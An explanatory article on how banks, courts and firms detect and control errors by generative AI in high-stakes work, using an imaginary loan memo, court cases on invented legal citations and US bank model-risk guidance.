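# Controls for errors made by generative AI systems in high-stakes decisions

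## Kinds of error and kinds of control

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or code in response to a request. The most important type for professional work is the large language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People now use these models to draft court filings, medical summaries, loan papers and financial reports. The drafts contain errors. Many would be harmless in an email, but some affect high-stakes decisions, where a mistake can seriously harm a person's health, liberty, rights or money, or an institution's soundness. A control is a measure that prevents an error, detects it before it does harm, or corrects it afterwards. Banks, hospitals and audit firms had controls long before they began using language models, and it is far from clear which of those controls work on machine-written drafts.

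Before a bank makes a loan, for example, its staff write a credit memo setting out who the borrower is, how the borrower will repay and why the bank should or should not lend. Suppose Marlow Packaging, an imaginary maker of cardboard boxes, wants to borrow $2 million for a new production line. The loan file contains the company's application, audited accounts and customer contracts, along with a market report from a trade association. A language model turns the file into a four-page memo that recommends approval. A loan officer reads and signs the memo, and the bank lends on her signature.

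### How a model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is therefore a product:

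p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A four-page memo takes a few thousand rounds. The probabilities come from training. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of text well, then adjust them further using human ratings and practice tasks.

Nothing in this loop looks up whether Marlow has a contract with a supermarket chain. The file is part of the text so far, so it shifts the probabilities, usually towards the right answer. But a sentence about a long-term contract may also be likely just because credit memos often contain one. Cleaner training data would not remove the problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that the training objectives would lead to errors even with error-free data. The argument does not depend on the way training rewards guessing, and it covers models that reason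 step by step or search for documents.

When a human colleague writes a muddled paragraph about cash flow, it is often because they have not understood the cash flow. A language model's output lacks this clue because it is smooth whether or not it is true. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) rejects surface plausibility as a test of hallucination because nearly every output of a current model would pass. Human readers still rely on it, however. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people graded the answers of anonymised models over three rounds of interdisciplinary tasks. The graders confused correctness with relevance, consistency and grounding in sources. As the tasks grew denser, they relied more on surface cues and so accepted wrong but well-formed answers. The tasks did not involve loan files, and a trained credit officer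 may do better with those.

### Five errors in one memo

**An invented fact.** The memo describes a five-year supply contract between Marlow and a national supermarket chain, but no such contract exists. An officer who searches the file for it will clearly see that it is missing.

**A cited source may not support the claim.** The memo says demand for cardboard packaging is growing at 6% a year and cites the trade association's report. The report exists, but its forecast for growth in demand is 2%, and the 6% is last year's rise in prices. Checking that the source exists will not catch this error, so somebody has to read the relevant page.

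**A decisive omission.** According to a note in the audited accounts, a customer that brings in 40% of Marlow's sales has given notice to leave, but the memo doesn't mention this. Every sentence in the memo can still be true, so a reviewer who checks each one against the file won't find the omission.

**A faulty inference from true facts.** Marlow has $900,000 a year available for debt payments and pays $600,000 a year on its existing loans. The new loan would add $400,000 a year. All these figures appear correctly in the memo. The model divides 900,000 by 600,000, gets 1.5 and concludes that Marlow can comfortably afford to borrow. But with the new loan, payments would total $1 million a year, so the correct ratio is 0.9 and the firm would fall $100,000 short every year.

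**Sound reasoning from a false premise.** Suppose instead that the model correctly divides by the full $1 million but starts from $1.4 million of available cash. The ratio is 1.4 and this bank requires 1.25, so approval follows. But the $1.4 million is Marlow's own hopeful figure from the application form, and the audited figure is still $900,000. Rechecking the logic would not reveal the error, and neither would comparing the memo with the application form, because the model copied the form accurately.

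Real drafts mix these errors. Kim and colleagues describe how a model can "snowball" incorrect information by elaborating on a flawed premise to keep the text coherent. A revenue forecast on page three may therefore rest on a contract that the model invented on page one.

### What to call them

The word "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, 2025). *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) applied the word to summaries and distinguished two kinds by where the faulty material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source document, while an extrinsic one adds material that is not in it. In an example from the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), the source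 dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019. A summary that gives the date as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination, and one that adds a remark about Chinese vaccine trials that is not in the source contains an extrinsic one.

In the Marlow memo, the 6% growth claim is intrinsic and the supermarket contract claim is extrinsic. Intrinsic claims are often easier to catch, according to *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), because a checker can look for a contradiction between the sentence and the source. An extrinsic claim can be true, as this one would be if Marlow had signed the contract and the model had picked it up from a news story in its training data. A bank should still treat the claim as a defect, because nobody at the bank could verify it from the file.

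The meanings of "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" hallucination have changed over time. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses "extrinsic" for content with no grounding in the model's training data and "intrinsic" for content that conflicts with the input, even if that content is correct. For example, if the input gives Google's founding year as 2001, the correct answer, 1998, counts as an intrinsic hallucination.

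Liu and colleagues try to settle such cases by making the standard explicit. Whoever tests for hallucination must specify a reference world (what is true for this task), a view (which part of it the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source takes priority when two disagree). An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. In the Marlow case, if audited accounts override the application form, the $1.4 million figure is false and the memo contains a hallucination. If the bank has never set a conflict policy, the definition cannot settle whether the figure is a hallucination. The definition also has a gap that matters for credit memos, because it covers only the claims an output contains and so excludes omissions such as the departing customer.

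The US standards agency NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) prefers "confabulation" to "hallucination". The generative AI profile (AI 600-1) of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) uses the term for false or erroneous content that a system presents confidently, and for output that departs from the prompt or contradicts earlier output in the same context. According to a footnote, some commenters objected that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to a machine. "Confabulation" also describes human behavior. Clinicians use it for the false statements with which some patients with brain damage fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) defends the word on the basis of this clinical meaning, because a hallucination is a sensory experience and an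 invented citation is more like a false memory.

The profile is voluntary guidance, and NIST's web page for the framework still listed it in mid-2026. The parent document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (NIST, 2023), is under revision. A White House plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but that list does not include confabulation. Other catalogues still use the older term, "hallucination". IBM's catalogue, described in *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), lists hallucination among the risks of a model's output, under robustness, with a cross-reference to NIST's term.

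Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly. They ask a model the same question in many wordings, none of which adds information. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", after people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. If the model gets every version wrong and never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation. Methods for correcting errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, so a developer can use the distinction to judge whether better wording might help or the model needs outside information. However, the test requires a known right answer, which a loan officer does not have when deciding on an application.

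A hallucination rate in a product brochure or research paper means little without a definition of "hallucination". Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with the word in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported doing so.

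Authors also disagree over whether reasoning errors are hallucinations. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, makes logical fallacies one of its main categories of hallucination, alongside factual errors and unfaithfulness to the input. NIST leans the same way, using "confabulated logic" for steps that purport to justify an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reserves "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods, a special case of model error, and Liu and colleagues separate hallucinations from errors of planning or reward. Including reasoning errors is reasonable, since "Marlow can comfortably afford the loan" is false whatever produced it, and would count as a hallucination under a literal reading of Liu and colleagues' own definition.

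The narrower usage is still better for designing controls. A tool that compares each figure in the memo with the accounts will miss the error in the ratio of 1.5, because the figures used to calculate it are all correct. It is therefore useful to reserve "hallucination" for output that states something false or unsupported as fact, and to use "reasoning error" for a wrong conclusion from a faulty inference, calculation or weighing of evidence, even where the stated facts are true.

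### Controls and the errors they leave

Auditors sort controls by when they act. A preventive control stops an error from happening. For example, the bank might bar the model from writing any figure that lacks a link to a page in the file. A detective control finds an error that has already happened, such as when the loan officer checks the memo against the accounts before signing. A corrective control repairs the damage and its cause. If the bank learns of Marlow's missing customer a month after the loan, it reassesses the credit, changes the drafting instructions and reviews other memos written under the same instructions.

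Inherent risk is the risk before any control acts, and residual risk is what remains after the controls have worked as well as they do in practice. The qualification matters, since a review that exists on paper and catches nothing leaves the inherent risk where it was. For a simple count of errors the relation is

remaining errors = N × e × (1 − c),

where N is the number of memos, e the share of memos in error and c the share of those errors that reviewers catch. The figures below are illustrative and come from no bank.

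| Memos | Share in error | Memos in error | Share caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 65% | 70 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| 50,000 | 0.2% | 100 | 30% | 70 |

Between the top two rows, the model's error rate falls by a factor of ten, but the errors left after review fall only by a factor of five, from 70 to 14, because reviewers now miss 70% of errors instead of 35%. If they still missed 35%, seven errors would remain. The drop in the catch rate is an assumption, but there are reasons to expect something like it. An officer who reads ten memos a day sees an error about once a week at the higher error rate and about once in ten weeks at the lower one, and the errors a better model still makes may well be subtler. In the bottom row, the bank has responded to the better model by using it five times as often, and 70 errors again remain after review.

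The count also gives every error the same weight. NIST measures risk by both the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, and 14 missed departing-customer errors could do more harm than 70 wrong growth forecasts.

### Bias, noise and automation bias

The size of c depends on people, and human judgment is subject to cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from a standard of accuracy or consistency. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman traced several such biases to the mental shortcuts people use when they estimate. In one demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' member states were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. This pull of a first number on a later estimate is called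 anchoring. The "$1.4 million" that the loan officer reads on opening the memo is also an anchor, and a far more believable one than a number from a wheel.

Noise is unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein report an exercise in which underwriters at an insurance company priced identical cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%; the median difference was 55%. Mean squared error, the usual measure of error, equals the bias squared plus the variance of the judgments, so a bank can reduce error by reducing either bias or noise. Models' answers also vary. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, a Llama model gave exactly the same wording across conditions only 34% of the time, although its answers were classified the same way, as right or as wrong in a particular way, 85% of the time.

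Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid, and others had only their instruments. Those without the aid did better on the monitoring task. Those with it made errors of omission, missing events that the aid failed to flag, and errors of commission, following a wrong recommendation although accurate instruments contradicted it. The bank officer makes an error of omission when she overlooks the departing customer because the memo does not mention it, and an error of commission when she accepts the $1.4 million with the audited accounts open beside her. NIST lists automation bias among the risks of generative AI and warns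 that it can make confabulation worse. It also names the opposite fault, an aversion that deprives experts of useful help.

A bank can use this research to design checks for its reviewers or for the model. For example, it can have the officer work out the repayment ratio before she sees the memo, so that the model's number cannot anchor hers. Checks for the model would rest on the assumption that models err in patterns similar to human ones. *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (Doleh and Chinnam, 2026) takes this second approach and proposes scoring AI systems on nine dimensions derived from cognitive science. One of these, control of hallucination, is based partly on Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The framework is still theoretical, and its predictions have not yet been tested against data.

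Evidence for one use does not carry over to the other. A model's output may shift towards the first number in a file for reasons unrelated to human anchoring, and a remedy that works on people may not work on the model. However, the model is easier to test, because the bank can run Marlow's file through it a hundred times with a single figure changed. No loan officer would review the same file that many times.

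## Invented citations in court filings

A lawyer can check a doubtful citation more easily than a loan officer can check Marlow's supermarket contract, because court decisions are public and the loan officer can search only the bank's own file. A citation in an American brief normally gives the case name plus the volume and page of a published series, so anyone can find the decision. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a paper in federal court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court in New York held that the rule requires lawyers, at the very least, to read the cases they cite.

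The first widely publicised failure of this control with generative AI was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Two New York lawyers submitted decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and a federal judge fined them $5,000. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, the judge found that they had acted in bad faith because they had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements to the court. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Simon Willison (2025) recalled hoping in 2023 that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but he had since come to think that hope was naive.

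### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In December 2024 the toy company Flycatcher sued many companies and individuals, including Affable Avenue, for trademark infringement and related wrongs. Affable Avenue's lawyer, Steven Feldman, practised alone. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes three papers that Feldman filed in the summer of 2025.

On June 20, Feldman filed the first, a brief asking the court to dismiss the case. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of errors. At least 13 of the cases did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman had quoted from them. Feldman answered that he could not verify some citations because he had given up an expensive research subscription. He asked MacMull to "run" the brief, meaning to check its citations. MacMull refused, and on June 26 he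 told the court.

Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. In his July response, Feldman compared lawyers to the scribes of Ashurbanipal's libraries and promised "database reconciliation procedures". Failla remarked that most lawyers call this legal research. Feldman also argued that he had behaved better than the lawyers in *Mata*, and supported this with a quotation he attributed to the *Mata* decision. The quotation came from a law firm's web article about the case and does not appear in the decision.

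In August, two weeks before a hearing on his conduct, Feldman submitted a proposed reply brief that cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, 908 F.3d 49. That decision does not exist, and the cited page is from a criminal appeal in another part of the country. Feldman had meant to cite a New York case with Himmelstein in its name, which he had cited correctly earlier in the same lawsuit.

Under oath at the hearing, he said that 14 of the 60 cases in his first brief did not exist, correcting the judge, who had said it was a quarter. He had run some of the brief's arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, then used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He never checked the citations himself because, he said, he did not have time. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, for free at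 a bar association library.

Feldman suggested that the checking software had introduced the errors, which would mean that the review made the brief worse. Failla did not believe him and concluded that AI had invented the cases, which would mean that three rounds of review left 14 invented cases in place. A second model can miss the first one's errors, and none of the three rounds required anyone to open a decision.

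On February 5, 2026, Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on the merits, with damages to be decided later. She had considered lesser penalties, but gave the most weight to Feldman's continued filing of false citations after another lawyer and the court had warned him. Affable bore the penalty, though it probably could not have checked the citations itself, because the law treats a lawyer's acts as the client's own. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable could presumably sue Feldman for malpractice.

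On October 9, 2026, Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyers who had exposed the errors. They had asked for $43,086.59. The National Law Review (2026) reports that she cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman practised alone and had limited means to pay. The figures imply about 73 hours of work at $575 an hour, including the time spent claiming the fees.

### A firm with several layers of review

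Feldman had no colleagues to catch his mistakes, but the law firm Goldberg Segalla had about 440 lawyers, and several of them handled the motion that led to the Circuit Court of Cook County's decision in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025). In January 2025 a jury awarded $24 million to the families of two children with brain damage from lead paint in a public housing apartment. The firm represented the housing authority and asked the judge to undo the verdict.

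Danielle Malaty, a partner, drafted parts of the motion with ChatGPT. One of the cases it gave her, *Mack v. Anderson*, did not exist. In it, the state's supreme court had supposedly allowed evidence of other sources of contamination. The trial judge in Malaty's case had barred such evidence. The citation also looked wrong because it pointed to the reports of the intermediate appeals court, not the supreme court.

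Malaty knew ChatGPT could hallucinate but said she had not realised it could invent whole cases. She told the judge she expected her work to go through several layers of review and was not the one signing it. Larry Mason, the lead partner, whose signature was on the motion, gave it what he called "a final look-through" for typos and for facts from the trial. He did not expect to check 58 cases. He relied for the law on a colleague who helped lead the firm's appeals group, and he planned to read the cases before oral argument. The firm's own lawyers said an assistant filed the papers from a template that already had Mason's electronic signature.

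Extra reviewers catch more invented cases only if each of them does the check. If three people each independently catch 65% of invented cases, together they would miss 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35, or about 4%. If each assumes that somebody else has read the cases, they miss all of them. In the earlier formula for remaining errors, c is then zero for this kind of error, however many reviewers there are.

Until March 12, 2025, the firm's policy barred lawyers from using AI without approval from the IT department and firm leadership. After that date, a lawyer who used AI had to review its output "meticulously". Malaty began using ChatGPT in January, while the ban was in force, and the firm filed the motion on March 17, after the policy changed. Neither version of the policy, as the order describes it, assigned anyone to confirm that the user had done the review. The ban may even have weakened the later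 checks. Mason told the judge that because of the ban he had no reason to suspect an invented case.

The judge, Thomas Cushing, accepted that a lead partner might not read every case his partners cite. But *Mack* was a new and favourable authority on a point that Mason had repeatedly argued and lost at trial, and Cushing thought that any reasonable inquiry would have included reading it. He also recommended that the lawyer who did the work, or actively supervised it, should sign the filing. A firm could go further and keep a sheet that lists each citation, the point it supports, the supporting page and the initials of the person who read that page, so that any missing entry is visible before filing.

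Mason told the court three times that the problem was limited to one case, although by then he had had 58 days to read the others. The families' lawyer read them and found 14 places in the motion where the cited case did not support the claim, along with false quotations and a second nonexistent case in other filings. Cushing ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and Mason to pay $10,000. He also struck two sections of the motion, so the housing authority lost its argument that the damages were excessive. Malaty paid nothing in this case because the Illinois rule applies only to those who sign a filing. She had already lost her job, and another judge had fined her $10 for similar citations.

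### What a lookup catches

The errors in these filings fall into a few types that closely match those in the Marlow memo. A nonexistent case is an invented fact. When a filing misstates a holding (what the court decided), it cites a real source that does not support the claim. The table adds omissions. The American Bar Association also tells lawyers to look for these, in its 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI.

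| Error | Example | Does looking up the citation catch it? | What else would? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, 908 F.3d 49 | Yes, if name, volume and page must all match | |
| False quotation from a real case | Feldman's quotation from *Mata* | No | Searching the decision for the words |
| Misstated holding | *Barry v. Owens-Corning*, below | No | Reading the decision |
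| Missing authority | A controlling case the brief leaves out | No | Fresh research |

Even the first row needs some care, because a search by case name alone can miss an error. When challenged about *Himmelstein*, Feldman produced a Google Scholar search showing a case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist., LLC*, and argued that this proved his citation existed. But that case had a different volume, page and year, and it concerned credit reports, not the New York consumer law he was discussing.

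The housing authority's motion cited *Barry v. Owens-Corning* as a decision in which the court had approved a reduction of excessive damages. In fact, the Illinois Supreme Court had declined to find a $12 million verdict excessive or to reduce it. Because *Barry* is a real case, looking up the citation would not reveal the error. Another real case, cited for a reduction in damages for pain and suffering, had never gone to trial. Spotting either error requires reading the decision, but no subtle legal judgment. Goldberg Segalla blamed AI for only the two nonexistent cases and did not explain the other errors, so some of them may be ordinary human carelessness.

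Lawyers who look up the cases and find fakes can still correct the brief badly. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill AI describes, lawyers deleted the fake cases from a brief but kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The judge called it a coverup. Deleting a citation makes the unsupported claim harder to notice because there is no longer a case to look up.

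Subtler errors may also be replacing invented cases. An intellectual property lawyer writing in Mondaq (2026) says that current tools often fabricate quotations from real cases or slightly distort holdings, and that both are harder to catch than a fictitious case name. One example is a Connecticut lawyer who used three AI tools and filed four false quotations and four misrepresented holdings. This is one practitioner's impression, and fabricated citations were still the most common type of error in decisions up to December 2025, according to Social Science Space's analysis of the largest public list of these cases.

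### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had 149 entries in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill AI found 2,184 on the page as updated on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

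By Vaquill AI's count, 885 of the American entries involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The list includes warnings and orders to explain as well as punishments.

None of this gives an error rate. The database is crowd-sourced, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), so it includes only what people notice and submit. Calculating a rate would also require the number of briefs that lawyers and litigants have written with AI, which nobody knows. The same article reports an eightfold rise in a year. The share of AI-assisted filings with a detected error would have quadrupled if the number of such filings doubled in that time, but fallen if it rose tenfold.

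eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, because in that case people should also have found many more old cases from 2023 and 2024. The argument is weaker than it looks. The database records decisions, and judges rarely go back to a closed lawsuit to check its citations. An invented case that nobody noticed in 2023 will probably never produce an entry. Still, it is hard to believe that detection alone accounts for a rise from 14 American entries with lawyers to 361.

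### Research tools made for lawyers

Several companies sell AI research tools that first search a collection of real decisions and then have a language model answer from the results. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, should reduce invented cases because the model is given real ones, but the model can still misstate a holding. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the best-known test of these tools, in which Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found hallucination rates between 17% and 33%. Their article, published in 2025, covers products of that period, and the rates for tools a firm would buy today may be higher or lower.

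In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a tool from the publisher of Westlaw, and the appeals court said the risk remained even with trusted vendors. Vaquill AI found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. About 57 of these mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. The Straits Times reports that the data suggest the specialised tools are more reliable, but these counts cannot establish that without figures for how many lawyers use each tool.

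A firm can test its own tool by checking a random sample of citations, but finding no errors doesn't prove that the tool is reliable. If 100 citations are all sound, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, the usual 95% upper confidence limit for zero errors in 100 trials. At that rate, a brief with 60 citations would contain nearly two bad ones on average. The test can help the firm choose between products, but a lawyer can't use it to identify the bad citations in a particular brief.

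### Sanctions and the price of checking

Judges have relied mainly on sanctions: fines, fee awards, suspensions and lost cases. Sanctions can prevent errors if the threat of them makes lawyers check their filings. This effect is hard to observe because Charlotin's database doesn't record briefs that someone read carefully for fear of a fine. Sanctions may therefore deter some errors even though the number of recorded cases is rising. After reviewing the earlier orders, Cushing concluded that they "have not stemmed the tide".

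The threat of punishment may deter only people who know they are taking a risk. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, believing it was now accurate. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined him $1,000. Self-represented litigants, who make up 59% of the American entries, have no law licence to lose and are less likely to follow news about legal ethics. Many use a chatbot because they cannot afford a lawyer.

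The usual penalty is also modest. Vaquill AI found a median payment of $3,000 among American entries that involved lawyers and a payment of more than a dollar. For a lawyer who thinks there is a 1% chance that anyone will notice, the expected penalty is $30, well below the price of an hour's checking. Damage to the lawyer's reputation may matter more, and some courts have become much harsher. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each over a brief about a fireworks show, according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*, and in June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers from practice before it for six months. Yet penalties don't seem to deter a few people. In a New York case described in the National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* (2026), a plaintiff that a judge had already sanctioned filed invented citations again,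 including in its brief opposing further sanctions.

Sanctions probably do more to encourage honesty after an invented citation is found than to prevent the error. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would likely have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Feldman's evasions and Mason's insistence on "one case" also made their penalties harsher. Lawyers therefore have a reason to admit an error before a judge relies on it.

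Judges often reply to excuses by pointing out how quick a lookup is. In a court order published by Justia, a judge told a lawyer who had filed at 11 p.m. on the due date that checking the citations on Lexis would have taken "only a few minutes". Nonexistent cases can be caught that quickly, which is a reason to rely less on deterrence and more on routine checks. A firm could refuse to file any brief until a clerk has run every citation through a database, whether or not anyone admits to using AI.

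But looking up the citations covers only the first row of the table, and a text search may cover much of the second. Reading all 58 cases, at twenty minutes each, would have taken Mason more than 19 hours, so a partner will be tempted to stop after the lookup, particularly if it finds no problems. Since June 2026, Florida has required everyone who signs a court filing to certify that they have verified any AI-generated content. Mason's signature already certified that he had made a reasonable inquiry, so another certification will help only if it leads someone to read the cases.

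### Opposing counsel as a further check

MacMull and the families' lawyer in Illinois caught errors that the authors had missed. An opponent is in some ways a better reviewer than a colleague because they had no part in the draft and have much to gain from finding a flaw in it. In *Dec v. Mullin* (March 2026), the Seventh Circuit appeals court suggested that opponents should routinely check for such errors.

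*7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* (Celeste Bott, 2026) describes the case of an immigrant who had been refused a visa waiver. Her lawyer's opening brief cited two nonexistent cases and an invented quotation. The lawyer, a former chief immigration judge, denied using AI and said she had presumably copied the passage from another brief, which she could no longer find. The judges found her denial plausible. If it was true, the invented cases had spread from one brief to another by ordinary copying, and a ban on AI at her firm would not have stopped them. The court only admonished the lawyer. It added that lawyers can now run whole briefs through Westlaw or Lexis to check them, and that the government's failure to notice the errors "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

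Hoffee and Berman (2026), in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, conclude that lawyers have no formal duty to check an opponent's citations, since Rule 11 covers what lawyers file themselves. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* (2026) that punishing lawyers whose own papers are accurate would be a slippery slope. Courts can still apply pressure through fee awards. Failla awarded fees to the lawyers who caught Feldman, while a California court refused them to lawyers who had won their appeal but had overlooked their opponent's fabricated citations.

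The opposing side's check on citations is weakest where the parties agree. According to a commentary in Mondaq (2026), the invented cases in *Dec* supported a legal standard that nobody disputed, so the government had little reason to look them up. In a California dispute over custody of a dog, one side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer didn't notice they were fake and copied them into a draft order, which the trial judge signed. On appeal, that lawyer's client argued that the judge had relied on fictitious law. The appeals court agreed, but held that the client had forfeited the point because his own lawyer had written the order.

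Lawyers on both sides of a case may cite decisions without reading them. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, each side filed citations that AI had invented. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case.

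## Bank supervision and generative models in the United States

Bank examiners ask banks how they know their models work even when the banks have done nothing wrong, whereas a court examines a lawyer's checking after an error has come to light. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number. Model risk is the risk of loss from decisions based on models that are wrong or wrongly used. SR 11-7 was the main American guide to managing this risk for fifteen years, and it was written for models that produce numbers.

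### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions from fields such as statistics or economics to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A typical example is a default model, which uses a borrower's debts, profits and payment history to estimate the probability that the borrower will fail to repay within a year. The inputs could be based on judgment, but the output had to be quantitative.

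A language model is a borderline case under the 2011 definition of a model. Its internal workings are numerical, but the loan officer receives four pages of prose. The tool looks like a model if its memo on Marlow Packaging ends with a risk rating from 1 to 10, but a bank could argue that it is not one if the memo ends with a paragraph recommending the loan.

The guidance named two sources of model risk. A model may contain fundamental errors that make its output inaccurate, such as the wrong repayment ratio in the Marlow memo, or people may misuse a sound model. For example, if the bank built the tool to summarise loan files and officers start approving loans because the summary sounds favourable, the bank has model risk even when every summary is accurate.

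The main defence was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to be objective. They need incentives to find faults, the competence to recognise them and enough influence to get them fixed. Much of their work is validation, which had three core elements in SR 11-7: evaluation of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

### Validating a memo writer

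To judge conceptual soundness, a validator reviews a model's design, assumptions and data. For a model that predicts loan defaults, she can ask why more debt raises the predicted risk and whether the loans used to build the model resemble the bank's own. A large language model has billions of parameters, and she cannot identify which ones determine how it treats a borrower's debt. The vendor usually keeps the training data secret, so she also can't tell how many good credit memos it included.

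SR 11-7 already told banks to ask vendors for test results and, where the code was closed, to rely more on benchmarking and sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input and watching the output. Sensitivity analysis works very well on language models. The validator can raise Marlow's existing debt payments from $600,000 to $800,000 a year, which lowers the correct repayment ratio from 0.9 to 0.75. If the memo still reports the old ratio, it has failed, and she can see this without defining a perfect memo. She can also delete the note about the departing customer. If the warning appears in the memo with the note and disappears without it, the model is probably taking the warning from the file. She can inspect the bank's own contribution by ordinary means too: the drafting instructions, the search that picks pages from the file, and the rule for which source to use when two disagree.

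Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what later happened, is much harder to apply to generative models. If a model predicts that 2% of 1,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects 20 defaults. Assuming that borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4, so 35 defaults would be strong evidence that the model is wrong. A memo contains no such number, and the loan's outcome is a poor test of the memo's accuracy. Marlow may repay its loan although the memo invented a contract, or default because of a factory fire that nobody could have foreseen. The bank also learns the outcome only years later, when it has probably replaced the model.

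The validator therefore has to grade the memo itself. Two good credit officers would write different memos about Marlow, so there is no single right answer to compare it with. She can check many of its claims one by one, including the ratio, the source of the 6% growth figure and whether the supermarket contract exists. She can also keep a separate list of facts that any acceptable memo must mention, such as the departing customer. Expert graders will sometimes disagree about the remaining judgments, such as "management is experienced".

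A default model gives the same answer whenever it gets the same inputs, so one run is enough. A language model may get Marlow's ratio right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. If an error appears in a share q of drafts of the same file, the chance of seeing it at least once in k drafts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

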